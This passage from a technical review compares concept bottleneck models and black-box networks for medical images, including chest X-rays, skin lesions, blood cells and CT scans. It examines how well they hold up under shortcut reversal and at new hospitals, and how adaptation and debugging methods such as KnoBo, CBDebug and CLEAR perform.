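|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| DenseNet | 93.2 | 20.9 | 66.0 | 90.6 | 50.3 | 71.0 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| PCBM-h | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
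| LSL | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

KnoBo had the highest average accuracy under reversal for both types of image. (Its five separate skin results average 71.9, slightly more than the published 70.5.)

Each model's drop in accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often it relied on the shortcut. Suppose a model follows the patient's group for a share s of patients and diagnoses the rest from real findings with accuracy a. It scores s + (1 − s)a with the original link and (1 − s)a with the reversed one, so the drop equals s. On X-rays, s is about 80% for the ViT, 65% for the linear probe and 31% for KnoBo, while a is between 84% and 86% for all three. Real models blend the two kinds of evidence for each patient, but the calculation suggests that KnoBo did better because it used the shortcut less, not because it was better at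 recognising disease.

### Where the gain came from

A concept layer alone did not give this protection. PCBM-h had the same concepts as KnoBo, yet when the shortcut was reversed, it scored almost exactly the same as the linear probe on both X-rays and skin lesions. Its black-box part allowed it to use the shortcut without relying on the concepts.

LaBo has no such part and still did only slightly better than the linear probe on X-rays and slightly worse on skin lesions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its use of confounded training data to choose the concepts. Its way of scoring them probably matters too. When Yang and colleagues replaced KnoBo's trained detectors with image-to-text scores like LaBo's, its overall X-ray result, which averages the linked and ordinary tests, fell from 73.7 to 69.9. *AnyBottle* (2026), which introduces a concept model that learns by imitating a black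 box, warns that such a model may reproduce the black box's shortcut instead of exposing it.

LSL shows how much the radiology reports contributed. On X-rays with the link reversed, KnoBo beat the linear probe by 28 percentage points, and LSL, which has no bottleneck, beat the probe by 24. On ordinary X-rays, though, LSL's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 73.1% for KnoBo. The main advantage of KnoBo's design over LSL on X-rays may therefore be that it preserved accuracy on ordinary images. The comparison doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect, because LSL also retrained the whole network and had no penalty on its weights.

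On skin lesions, KnoBo's lead over LSL was larger, but most of it came from the test that reversed the hospital shortcut, where KnoBo scored 77.5% and LSL 27.9%. On the other four skin tests, KnoBo averaged 70.5% and LSL 66.9%. Most of these tests had about 300 images, so chance could move a single result by around five points in either direction.

The medical articles made less difference than the paper's title suggests. When GPT-4 wrote the concepts without any documents, the overall result on X-rays was 72.9, compared with 73.7 for concepts from PubMed and 72.4 for concepts from textbooks. On skin lesions, it was 77.7 without documents and 78.2 with PubMed. Removing the penalty on the weights lowered the overall result by two points on X-rays but only 0.1 on skin lesions.

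### Three X-ray tests at or below chance

KnoBo's average of 58.8% on X-rays combines two good results with three poor ones.

| Link reversed at test | ViT | Linear probe | LSL | KnoBo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 48.2% | 71.4% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| Sex | 30.9% | 46.7% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Dataset | 0.1% | 6.8% | 31.8% | 52.3% |
| Position | 2.7% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Age | 3.2% | 11.4% | 53.8% | 38.8% |

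In the last three tests, KnoBo was far more accurate than the ViT, but its accuracy was still only about chance. With the original links, it had scored between 89% and 96% on the same three tasks. Reversing the links should have made much less difference if KnoBo's concept scores had reflected only the findings they were named for. The scores evidently still contained information about the patient's age and position and the source of the image.

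This may be leakage, or the detectors may have learned to predict findings from features that often accompany them. Patients who have their X-ray lying down are usually too ill to stand, so a detector trained on hospital reports could learn to associate that view with fluid around the lungs. Yang and colleagues did not test which explanation is right.

A concept can also describe the shortcut itself. Two medical students reviewed 300 of the generated concepts, drawn from several sources, and judged some irrelevant, including a question about whether the lesion involved the face and scalp. In the test that ties malignancy to the head or the limbs, that question would give the model the shortcut directly. KnoBo scored 58.8% on that test, its lowest skin result. Anyone who read the list of concepts could have removed such a question beforehand.

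### The cost on ordinary images

On ordinary skin images, KnoBo was 78.1% accurate and the ViT 84.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the machine-written descriptions, which were fewer and poorer than the radiologists' reports and so produced weaker detectors. They still rank KnoBo first on skin overall, at 78.2 against 77.9, but that ranking depends on giving the linked tests half the weight. A hospital whose patients and cameras resembled those in the training data would do better with the ViT.

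On ordinary X-rays, KnoBo was close to the linear probe and more accurate than the ViT on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, COVID-QU, the ViT scored 96.5% and KnoBo 88.0%. Some of the ViT's advantage there could come from the same kind of hidden difference that misled the early COVID-19 detectors, which a random split would not reveal.

### An earlier version without trained detectors

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, had already reversed links in chest X-rays, using a simpler concept model. GPT-4 listed the concepts from memory, and a network called BioViL, pretrained to match X-rays with text, scored them without further training:

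s_c = average over image patches p of cos(t_c, v_p)

Here t_c is BioViL's numerical representation of the concept's wording and v_p is its representation of a patch of the X-ray. The cosine is high when the two are similar. A linear layer then turned these scores into a diagnosis.

| Test | Network trained end to end | Linear probe on BioViL | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex reversed | 21.7% | 71.6% | 79.6% |
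| Age reversed | 3.3% | 9.4% | 50.7% |
| Age reversed, link 90% in training | 13.8% | 13.7% | 53.4% |
| COVID-19 or other pneumonia, new source | 51.7% | 51.1% | 62.4% |

In the sex test, the choice of pretrained network affected accuracy more than the concept layer did. A linear probe on CLIP, a general-purpose network, scored 21.3%. Switching to BioViL added 50 points, and the concept layer added another eight. In the age test, nearly all of the improvement came from the concept layer, but it raised accuracy only to chance level. That improvement also depended heavily on BioViL, since the same concept model built on CLIP scored 15.0%.

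The last row is closer to a real change of hospital, because the pneumonia images came from one hospital system in training and another at test, and nobody reversed a shortcut. However, the training images of pneumonia came from children aged one to five, so a network could partly succeed by recognising small children. The concept model did better than the black boxes here, though 62.4% is still poor for a choice between two diagnoses.

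The wording of the concepts greatly affected accuracy. On the age test, it was 50.7% with GPT-4's list, 44.8% with descriptions by radiologists and 38.5% with concepts that GPT-4 extracted from real reports. Yan and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for random visual features of a photo and used those as concepts on an ordinary test with six diagnoses. The model was still 56.0% accurate, compared with 63.3% for the proper list and 17% for guessing, so most of its accuracy evidently didn't depend on the concepts having medical meaning.

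KnoBo's trained detectors seem to be an improvement. KnoBo scored higher on all four ordinary X-ray datasets that both studies used, by ten points on COVID-QU and by one to three on the others, although the underlying image networks also differed. The age results are not comparable, because Yan and colleagues contrasted patients aged 16 or under with those aged 70 or over.

### How a reversed test differs from a new hospital

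When every training patient in one group has the same diagnosis, the training data can't show whether the group or the disease explains the label. A model can learn to use the disease instead of the group only if it has information from elsewhere, such as the radiology reports. The tests therefore measure the value of outside knowledge well, but a model trained only on the diagnostic labels cannot be expected to do well on them. Yang and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its accuracy on images that kept the original link between group and diagnosis, which favours versions that use the shortcut.

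Real training data contain exceptions to the shortcut, such as old people with normal X-rays, but a few may not be enough to stop a model from relying on it. In Yan and colleagues' test, when the shortcut matched the label in 90% of training images, the black boxes scored below 14%. Fish and LISA, two methods designed to counter shortcuts, did little better, at 17.0% and 14.2%.

A new hospital is also unlikely to reverse a link completely. If the two groups are equally common among patients with each diagnosis, half the patients fit the original link and half fit the reversed one, so a model's expected accuracy is the average of its two results. That average is 57% for the ViT and 74% for KnoBo on X-rays, and 72% and 78% on skin lesions. KnoBo's lead shrinks from 42 points to 17 on X-rays and from 23 to about 7 on skin lesions. By the same reasoning, the ViT would be more accurate than KnoBo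 if the original link held for more than about 86% of X-ray patients or 70% of skin patients.

Performance has usually dropped less when models were moved between real hospitals than when the shortcut was reversed. Zech and colleagues' network trained only on NIH data had an AUROC 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than on its internal test, and their network trained only on Mount Sinai data dropped by 0.085 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than on its internal test.

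A reversed test can still catch shortcuts that external validation misses. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam even at new hospitals. If these features are related to COVID-19 in the same way at the original and new hospitals, a model that uses them will keep its accuracy. Reversing the relationship would expose the shortcut, but only if someone has thought of it and recorded it for each patient. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues learned why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white inverted.

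## Blood-cell and skin images from other laboratories

White blood cells come in five main types, and the proportions of each help doctors diagnose leukaemia, allergies and other conditions. A technician spreads blood on a glass slide, stains it and photographs the cells through a microscope. Because laboratories use different stains, microscopes and cameras, the cytoplasm (the material around a cell's nucleus) may look blue in one collection and pink in another. These differences are enough to make concept models fail, even when no one has deliberately reversed a shortcut.

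Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained concept models on PBC, a collection of blood-cell images with labels for 11 concepts such as nucleus shape and granule colour. They tested the models on other PBC images and on two collections with different stains and equipment, Scirep (2,019 images) and RaabinWBC (4,339). They also trained models to tell benign from malignant skin conditions, using 910 photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k and 22 concepts such as "ulcer" and "scar". They tested these models on 656 photographs from another collection, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI).

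The scores here are macro F1 scores. For one cell type, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cells labelled as that type that belong to it) and recall (the share of cells of that type that the model labels correctly). The macro score averages F1 over the types, so rare types count as much as common ones. With VGG16 as the concept detector, a plain concept model scored 99.8 out of 100 on PBC, 66.3 on Scirep and 54.5 on RaabinWBC. On skin images, the best plain VGG16 model fell from 76.6 to 58.9.

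### Weighting concepts as a pathologist does

Pang and colleagues thought the models might do better if they relied on the same concepts as an expert. They asked a pathologist to rate each concept's importance for each cell type as high, medium or low. Granule colour, for example, matters a lot for recognising an eosinophil, which has red granules, but cell shape matters little.

During training, they measured how much the model itself depended on each concept. They set the concept's scores to zero and recorded Δ, the resulting change in the probability of each cell type. They then added a penalty to the usual training errors:

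λ × (Σ |1 − Δ| over high-rated concepts + Σ |Δ| over low-rated concepts)

The penalty shrinks as the prediction depends more on the high-rated concepts and less on the low-rated ones. Unlike KnoBo's penalty, which acts on the weights of a single layer, this one acts on the prediction, so it also works when f has several layers.

The penalty changed what the model relied on. According to Pang and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials*, removing granule colour changed the probability of "eosinophil" by 0.20 before the alignment and 0.40 after it. Removing granule type, which the pathologist had rated low for eosinophils, changed the probability by 0.18 before the alignment and 0.05 after it.

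| Training of the concept model | F1 on Scirep | F1 on RaabinWBC |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| Random alignment | 67.4 | 52.7 |
| Pathologist's ratings | 70.5 | 58.4 |

The ratings added about four points on each outside collection, and random alignment did not, so the medical content seems to have mattered. But most of the drop remained, and the confidence intervals overlap and are based on only three training runs. On DDI, the gain ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points across six versions of the model.

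The gain also depended on λ. With λ at 0.3, the score on Scirep fell to 60.7, below the plain model's score, and with λ at 5, the score on RaabinWBC fell to 34.0. The table used a λ of 1. Results on PBC gave no reason to choose that value, since the model scored slightly higher there without any alignment. If λ was chosen using the outside results, those collections were not fully held out.

He, Tang and colleagues (2025) later had less success with the method. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, they retrained such models with two image networks and tested them on the same three outside collections. Alignment lowered F1 in four of the six comparisons, in one case from 27.1 to 10.2.

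### The network behind the concepts

Pang and colleagues did not test a black box, so their results can't show whether the concept layer helped or hurt. The nearest comparison is a study involving two of the same researchers but a different pair of collections. In *Benchmarking White Blood Cell Classification Under Domain Shift*, Tsutsui, Su and Wen (2023) trained black boxes on RaabinWBC and tested them on 257 images from the LISC collection. VGG16's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 74.4%. The accuracy of ResNet50, a newer and more widely used network, fell from 98.5% to 23.1%, when guessing would give 20%.

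They traced the collapse to batch normalisation, a step in ResNet50 that rescales the network's internal features using averages from the training images. Adding this step to VGG16 cut its accuracy on LISC to 33.7%. Replacing it in ResNet50 with a version that rescales each image separately raised accuracy to 73.1%.

Concept models use the same networks to detect their concepts, so they can have the same fault. He and colleagues tested a plain concept model on RaabinWBC and found it 75.1% accurate with VGG16 and 37.4% with ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet50. They did not investigate why, but batch normalisation is a likely cause. The choice of network made a far larger difference than the pathologist's ratings did in either study.

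### Correcting concepts with a few labelled images

He and colleagues' own method adjusts a trained concept model to a new laboratory without retraining it. It needs a few images from that laboratory, for example four of each cell type, labelled with the diagnosis or cell type but not with concepts. It works as follows:

1. On images from the original source, record the mean and standard deviation of every concept score for each class (a cell type or a skin diagnosis).
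2. Run the model on the new images and collect the concept scores for each class.
3. Add the original mean to the new scores and compute the standard deviation of the combined list. Flag the concept for that class if the result is at least τ times the original standard deviation. He and colleagues set τ to 1.4 for skin and 1.1 for blood cells.
4. If a concept is flagged for more than half the classes, treat it as wrongly activated and multiply its score by zero from then on.
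5. If a concept is flagged for fewer classes, but its original mean for a flagged class was above 0.5, treat it as under-activated and double its score.

Suppose a concept's scores for one class originally had a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and all four new images score 0.50. The standard deviation of the new scores is zero, but adding the original mean as a fifth value raises it to 0.16. This is above the threshold of 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.07, so the method flags the concept.

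This method might mask a concept such as cytoplasm colour, because cytoplasm is mostly blue in PBC and pink in RaabinWBC. Masking stops a misleading score from affecting the prediction, but the detector still can't recognise the concept.

He and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole concept model on the same new images. The table shows results with eight images per class for skin and four for blood cells.

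| Network and new collection | F1, unchanged | F1, concepts corrected | F1, fine-tuned | Source accuracy, corrected | Source accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, DDI (skin) | 58.7 | 60.8 | 56.6 | 74.4% | 61.4% |
| ResNet34, DDI (skin) | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| VGG16, Scirep | 70.9 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| ResNet34, Scirep | 69.3 | 71.7 | 85.9 | 99.7% | 92.2% |
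| VGG16, RaabinWBC | 50.1 | 51.6 | 78.3 | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| ResNet34, RaabinWBC | 27.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 99.8% | 63.0% |

Correcting the concepts changed accuracy at the original source by at most one percentage point. On skin images, it also beat fine-tuning at the new site. With only four images per class, VGG16's accuracy on DDI rose from 65.7% to 70.3%, though its F1 rose by less than two points.

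On blood-cell images from the new site (RaabinWBC), fine-tuning VGG16 with twenty labelled images raised its F1 by 28 points, while correcting the concepts gave a gain of only 1.5 points. In the published reviews of He and colleagues' paper, one referee recommended rejection partly because of a similar gap.

Fine-tuning on diagnoses alone can change what the concept scores mean. This may matter more to the hospital receiving the model than lost accuracy on the original hospital's images, since the original hospital can keep its own copy. In their reply to the referees, He and colleagues reported that replacing predicted skin concepts with the true ones steadily improved their corrected model but did little for the fine-tuned one, or made it worse. A hospital that wants doctors to check and correct the findings might therefore choose the corrected model even if its accuracy improves less.

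### Adapting to unlabelled images

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2025), in *CONDA*, adapt a concept model to a new site without any labels from it. Two black boxes built on the same pretrained network guess the label of each new image, and the method keeps the more confident guess. One is a linear probe trained at the original site; the other compares the image with a written description of each class. CONDA then makes three changes:

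- It adjusts the concept detectors so that the scores of images with a given guessed label look like the original scores for that class.
- It refits the final layer to the guessed labels.
- It adds a few new concepts, also fitted to the guessed labels, in case the original list was incomplete.

These changes correspond to the three ways a concept model can fail at a new site. The medical test used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images, some showing cancer. The models were trained on images from three hospitals, then adapted to another hospital with different staining and equipment. The figures are accuracy averaged over the two classes.

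| Model | Original hospitals | New hospital, unchanged | New hospital, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General bank of concepts | 89.1% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| Concepts written by GPT-3 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Concepts learned from the images | 97.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Linear probe (black box) | 92.1% | 93.7% | not tested |

Adaptation improved the two models with named concepts by about 1.5 points, but all three adapted models did worse than the unadapted linear probe. Adaptation uses labels guessed by black boxes, so it tends to pull a concept model towards their answers. This can hurt a model that was already better than the black boxes, as happened to the model with learned concepts. Those concepts also lack reliable names.

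Adaptation does more harm when the guessed labels are poor. When Choi and colleagues added heavy noise to photographs of cats and dogs, one concept model's accuracy fell from 89.0% before adaptation to 67.6% after the first two changes. On Camelyon17, using the true labels instead of guesses raised the accuracy of the model with the general concept bank to 94.8%. This is an upper limit, since a hospital without labels could not do the same.

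### Removing suspect concepts

A developer can also try to remove a shortcut before using the model at other sites. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) introduces CBDebug, in which a person or a language model reads the list of concepts and marks those that shouldn't affect the diagnosis. Deleting the marked concepts is often not enough, because the remaining ones may carry the same information.

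CBDebug therefore uses the deleted concepts' scores to change the training data. It trains a classifier to tell real pairs of scores and diagnoses from pairs in which the diagnoses have been shuffled. If η is the classifier's estimated probability that an image's pair is shuffled, the image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

CBDebug gives low weights to images that fit the shortcut and high weights to exceptions. It also blends pictures of the unwanted concept into some of the low-weight images, then retrains the model.

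The skin test used ISIC, a collection of lesion images with possible shortcuts such as rulers, ink marks and gel bubbles. GPT-3.5 marked the concepts, and no dermatologist took part.

| Version of the model | AUROC on skin lesions (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.39 ± 0.04 |
| Marked concepts deleted | 0.42 ± 0.17 |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 0.38 ± 0.06 |
| New weights only | 0.53 ± 0.05 |
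| Full CBDebug | 0.58 ± 0.12 |

The original model did worse than chance, which suggests that it relied on a shortcut whose link with cancer differed between the training and test images. CBDebug removed much of this error, but the resulting model was only slightly better than chance, and its results varied widely between three training runs.

Six computer science students provided the human feedback. For the models with written concepts, their agreement on what to remove averaged only 51% for birds and 45% for cats and dogs. Retraining with their choices still raised accuracy on the hardest group of bird images from 25.8% to 51.9%, while deleting the concepts without retraining lowered it to 13.9%.

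### Guiding a black box with a concept

*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) presents LCRReg, which uses medical knowledge without a bottleneck. The task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. An early sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

Corbetta and colleagues pasted patches containing microaneurysms onto images of healthy retinas, and pasted healthy patches onto others for comparison. They found the direction in the network's internal features that best separated the two sets, and used a penalty during training to push the features to line up with it. The network could still use any other information in the image, so it remained a black box.

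The researchers trained the models on one collection, APTOS, and tested them on five others. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | APTOS | Average of five outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.8% | 57.2% |
| With LCRReg | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| PCBM-h | 96.4% | 59.8% |
| PCBM-h with LCRReg | 95.2% | 61.2% |

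PCBM-h, the concept model with an added black-box part, gained more than LCRReg, and the two together gained four points. But all four models lost more than 30 points outside APTOS, so neither the concept guidance nor the concept layer came close to preventing the drop.

### Would a black box gain as much?

None of these studies adapted a concept model and a black box with the same target images and compared the gains. He and colleagues fine-tuned only concept models, and Choi and colleagues did not adapt their black boxes. CBDebug and LCRReg use no target images, but CBDebug's image weights could also help to train a black box once someone has identified the shortcut.

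The limited evidence gives little reason to expect a concept model to gain more than a black box. Fine-tuning on blood cells produced the largest gains, and it used only cell-type labels, which would work equally well for a black box. Masking and doubling scores doesn't depend on the scores having names either. A researcher could apply the same rule to a black box's unnamed internal features to test whether the concepts themselves contribute to the gain.

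Black-box models don't always benefit from adaptation either. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compared 20 methods for adapting networks that outline organs or lesions in medical images. No method was best in all conditions, and several did much worse when the hospital or device changed greatly.

If a model has been adapted on images from a new laboratory, testing it on more images from that laboratory is not a test on a fully unseen cohort. The skin results from He and colleagues are consistent with a test on 636 of the 656 DDI images, so they probably excluded the images used for adaptation, but the test images still came from the same collection. CONDA adapts to each batch of images and then makes predictions on that same batch. Its accuracy is a reasonable estimate for a model that keeps adapting at the hospital where it was tested, but not for a fixed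 model sent to another hospital.

Blood-cell images carry a further risk because one slide can supply many of them. If some are used for adaptation and others for testing, the same patients appear in both. *WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that keeps each patient's images in a single set. However, all its images come from one site, and the organisers imitate a change of scanner by adding noise, blur and changes in lighting. Showing that an adapted model works elsewhere would require testing it on patients from a third laboratory whose images were not used in the adaptation.

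## Chest X-rays and CT scans scored against a bank of radiology findings

The medical concept models described so far used at most a few hundred findings. *CLEAR* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores each chest X-ray against 368,294 short observations taken from radiology reports. A list this long might reduce the accuracy a model loses at a new hospital, or it might only make the cause of the loss easier to find. The evidence is better for the second benefit, which a black-box model can also provide.

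### How CLEAR scores an X-ray

CLEAR works in four steps:

1. An image network and a text network train together on 873,342 pairs of X-rays and reports. Each network turns its input into 768 numbers, and training makes an X-ray's numbers similar to those of its own report and unlike those of other reports.
2. A language model splits reports into observations such as "tiny left pleural effusion" and "no signs of pneumonia".
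3. For a new X-ray, the score for each observation is the cosine similarity between the image's 768 numbers and the observation's.
4. A second language model represents the meaning of each observation as 4,096 numbers. CLEAR adds up these representations, using the scores as weights, to get an embedding of the X-ray.

In symbols,

embedding(x) = Σ_j s_j(x) e_j

where s_j(x) is the X-ray's score for observation j and e_j is the representation of that observation's meaning. Take an invented version with two numbers per observation, in which "pleural effusion" is (1, 0), "fluid around the lung" is (0.9, 0.1) and "rib fracture" is (0, 1). An X-ray that scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on these has the embedding (0.86, 0.14), which points in nearly the same direction as the two phrases about fluid.

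Han and colleagues use CLEAR in three ways. The zero-shot method, which needs no diagnostic labels, compares the embedding with phrases such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" and converts the two similarities into a probability. The linear probe takes the embedding as input, and the concept bottleneck model (CBM) takes the scores for a selected set of observations.

The embedding itself is a weak bottleneck. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to CT scans and note that steps 3 and 4 amount to one fixed linear transformation of the image network's 768 numbers. The hundreds of thousands of scores therefore contain no more information than those 768 numbers. If the image network has encoded a hospital shortcut, a linear probe on the embedding may still be able to use it.

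The CBM restricts the information more, but some of its selected observations are odd. One *CLEAR* observation is "Bilateral pleural effusion has worsened", but a single X-ray can't show change over time, so the score must reflect something else, perhaps how severe the effusion is. Another describes a collapsed lung with a "chest tube in place", and the tube is a sign of treatment.

### Which hospitals were new to the model

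| Test data | X-rays | Pretraining images from the same hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, US | 500 | 223,228 |
| Vietnam | 3,000 | None |
| Spain | 7,943 | None |
| Indiana, US | 7,466 | None |

A referee for *CLEAR* asked whether the same patients could appear in both the training and test data. Han and colleagues reply in the peer review file that none of the 500 Stanford test patients were in the pretraining data. They also trained the linear probes and CBMs only on labelled X-rays from Boston.

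Han and colleagues count Stanford among their "external test sets". Stanford is external to the classifiers, which were trained in Boston, but the underlying image network was trained on more than 200,000 Stanford X-rays. They also chose the language model for step 4 by its results on 200 other Stanford X-rays. The Stanford results therefore come from unseen patients at a hospital whose X-rays were used to build the system. Only the Vietnam, Spain and Indiana sets test the whole system on new hospitals.

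### Results by finding

Han and colleagues compared CLEAR with CheXzero, a 2022 black-box model also trained on X-rays and reports. The table gives zero-shot AUROCs, with CLEAR first in each pair. The last row gives the unweighted average AUROC across all findings tested at each site.

| Finding | Vietnam | Spain | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.937 / 0.889 | 0.835 / 0.816 | 0.882 / 0.823 |
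| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 0.782 / 0.936 | 0.825 / 0.896 | 0.840 / 0.902 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.904 / 0.959 | 0.966 / 0.965 | 0.935 / 0.937 |
| Consolidation | 0.877 / 0.905 | 0.916 / 0.875 | 0.926 / 0.874 |
| Nodule (with masses in Vietnam) | 0.793 / 0.662 | 0.665 / 0.546 | 0.586 / 0.518 |
| Average | 0.782 / 0.750 | 0.699 / 0.668 | 0.708 / 0.673 |

At all three sites, CLEAR did better on pneumonia and nodules and worse on enlarged hearts. In Vietnam, the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap for pneumonia or for enlarged hearts, so neither result is likely to be due to chance. Overall, CLEAR did better on 12 of 21 findings in Vietnam, 35 of 55 in Spain and 17 of 30 in Indiana. A hospital would need to choose between the two models based on what it wanted to detect.

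Most of CLEAR's average lead in Vietnam comes from a single label, "no finding", on which CheXzero had an AUROC of 0.139. This means CheXzero usually rated healthy patients as less likely to be healthy than patients with findings. The wording may be the cause, because the standard method forms the opposite of each label by putting "no" in front of it, which gives "no no finding". Without this label, the averages in Vietnam are 0.786 for CLEAR and 0.780 for CheXzero.

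The comparison can't show whether the bank of observations helped, because CLEAR also learned from 273,004 X-rays that became available only in 2025, three years after CheXzero. The choice of language model in step 4 mattered far more than the difference between CLEAR and CheXzero. Averaged over six ways of wording the phrases, the AUROC in Vietnam was 0.774 with SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the model chosen for CLEAR, and 0.549 with BiomedBERT, a model trained on biomedical text. The image network and the observations were the same in both cases.

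At Stanford, linear probes on CLEAR had an average AUROC of 0.870 over 13 labels, compared with 0.833 for probes on CheXzero. Nearly half of that difference came from collapsed lungs, for which CLEAR scored 0.894 and CheXzero 0.679. Enlarged hearts were again an exception, with CLEAR scoring 0.867 and CheXzero 0.881.

### Calibration

Han and colleagues reported the expected calibration error (ECE) after a referee asked for calibration results. ECE is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across groups of predictions with similar predicted risk, so lower is better.

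| Model | Stanford | Vietnam | Spain | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, zero-shot | 0.299 | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.478 |
| CLEAR CBM | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Standard CBM | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.025 |

CLEAR's zero-shot probabilities can't be used as estimates of risk because they typically fall between 0.45 and 0.53, even for findings that few patients have. CheXzero's zero-shot probabilities have the same problem, with almost identical errors. The linear probes were much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error at Stanford of 0.072 for CLEAR and 0.076 for CheXzero.

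A low ECE is easy to achieve when findings are rare, so the CBM's figures are less impressive than they look. If 3% of patients have a finding and a model gives every patient a risk of 3%, its ECE is zero even though it can't tell patients apart (its AUROC is 0.5). The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, also reflects how well a model tells patients apart. By that measure, the CLEAR CBM and the standard CBM tied in Indiana at 0.032, and the CLEAR CBM was slightly worse in Vietnam, at 0.029 against 0.026.

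### Repairing a misleading probe

One referee called CLEAR an incremental advance on CheXzero and described CLEAR's interpretability as "conceptual rather than actionable". Han and colleagues responded with an experiment on enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the part of the chest that contains the heart and large blood vessels.

Zero-shot CheXzero had an AUROC of 0.896 for this label at Stanford, but its linear probe, trained on the Boston labels, had only 0.728. CLEAR's AUROC also fell with training, to 0.727. Han and colleagues ranked the observations by their influence on the CLEAR probe and found that most of the top ones described atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Atelectasis and this label often occurred together in the Boston data, so the probe had learned to treat atelectasis as a sign of this label.

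They then kept only the 49,167 observations about the central chest and refitted the linear classifier, without retraining the image network. The AUROC rose to 0.784. The reported margin of ±0.001 is the variation between 20 training runs on the same data. With 500 test patients, chance could shift an AUROC near 0.75 by at least 0.04, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The repair also recovered only part of the loss. CheXzero without any of the harmful training on the Boston labels was still well ahead, and it was the best of these models for this label.

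Han and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they say that a black box makes this kind of repair "fundamentally impossible". CheXzero also has a text network, so researchers could score its images against the same observations, look for the atelectasis problem and fit a restricted classifier. They would need the bank of observations, but they would not have to change CheXzero.

The same referee objected that the scores reflect statistical similarity and don't verify that a finding is present in the image. Han and colleagues accepted this and stopped describing predictions as "traceable" to observations. They also asked three radiologists to rate the ten most influential observations for each of 13 labels. On average, the radiologists judged 89.8% relevant to the diagnosis, 10.2% valid but not specific to it, and none to be artefacts. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, they judged 80%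 non-specific, which agrees with the audit. But they were rating the wording of the observations, and a score can respond to something in the image other than the finding it is named after, as the altered bird pictures showed for other concept detectors.

### Checking predictions of 221 diagnoses

In a broader check on CT scans, Wu and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts the diagnoses in a patient's health record relies on signs of each disease or on things that tend to accompany it. They trained their system, ACT, on scans and reports from 38,317 patients, and its bank contains 376,194 observations.

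They tested it on four collections, not all of them external.

| Test data | Patients | What they tested | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE, chest | 973 | Image-text network | Internal |
| Penn Medicine, chest and abdomen | 21,358 | Image-text network | External |
| RSNA-2023, abdominal injuries | 629 | Image-text network | External |
| INSPECT, lung arteries | 2,223 | Embedding built from observations | New kind of scan for the image network, internal for the linear probes |

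On the same 18 chest findings, the average zero-shot AUROC was 0.749 on CT-RATE and 0.689 at Penn. Some of this drop may come from the labels, which Wu and colleagues extracted from Penn's reports with their own rules. ACT had a higher average than the five comparison models on every collection. But these tests compared images directly with the names of findings and did not use the observation-based embedding. The external results therefore support the image-text network, but they don't show whether the bank of observations makes predictions hold up better at a new hospital.

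The 221 diagnoses come from INSPECT. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on 12,992 of its patients and tested them on others. The average AUROC was 0.709 with ACT's embedding and 0.662 with that of CT-CLIP, an earlier CT network. ACT's image network had not been trained on scans of the lung arteries, but the probes were trained on patients from the same source as the test patients, so shortcuts could have raised their AUROCs.

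To find out what the probes relied on, Wu and colleagues calculated

a_qj = w_q · ẽ_j

Here w_q is the weight vector of the probe for diagnosis q, and ẽ_j is the language representation of observation j after subtracting the bank's average and rescaling. A high value means that the probe's weights point in the direction of that observation. They averaged the values over 20 fits and ranked all the observations for each diagnosis.

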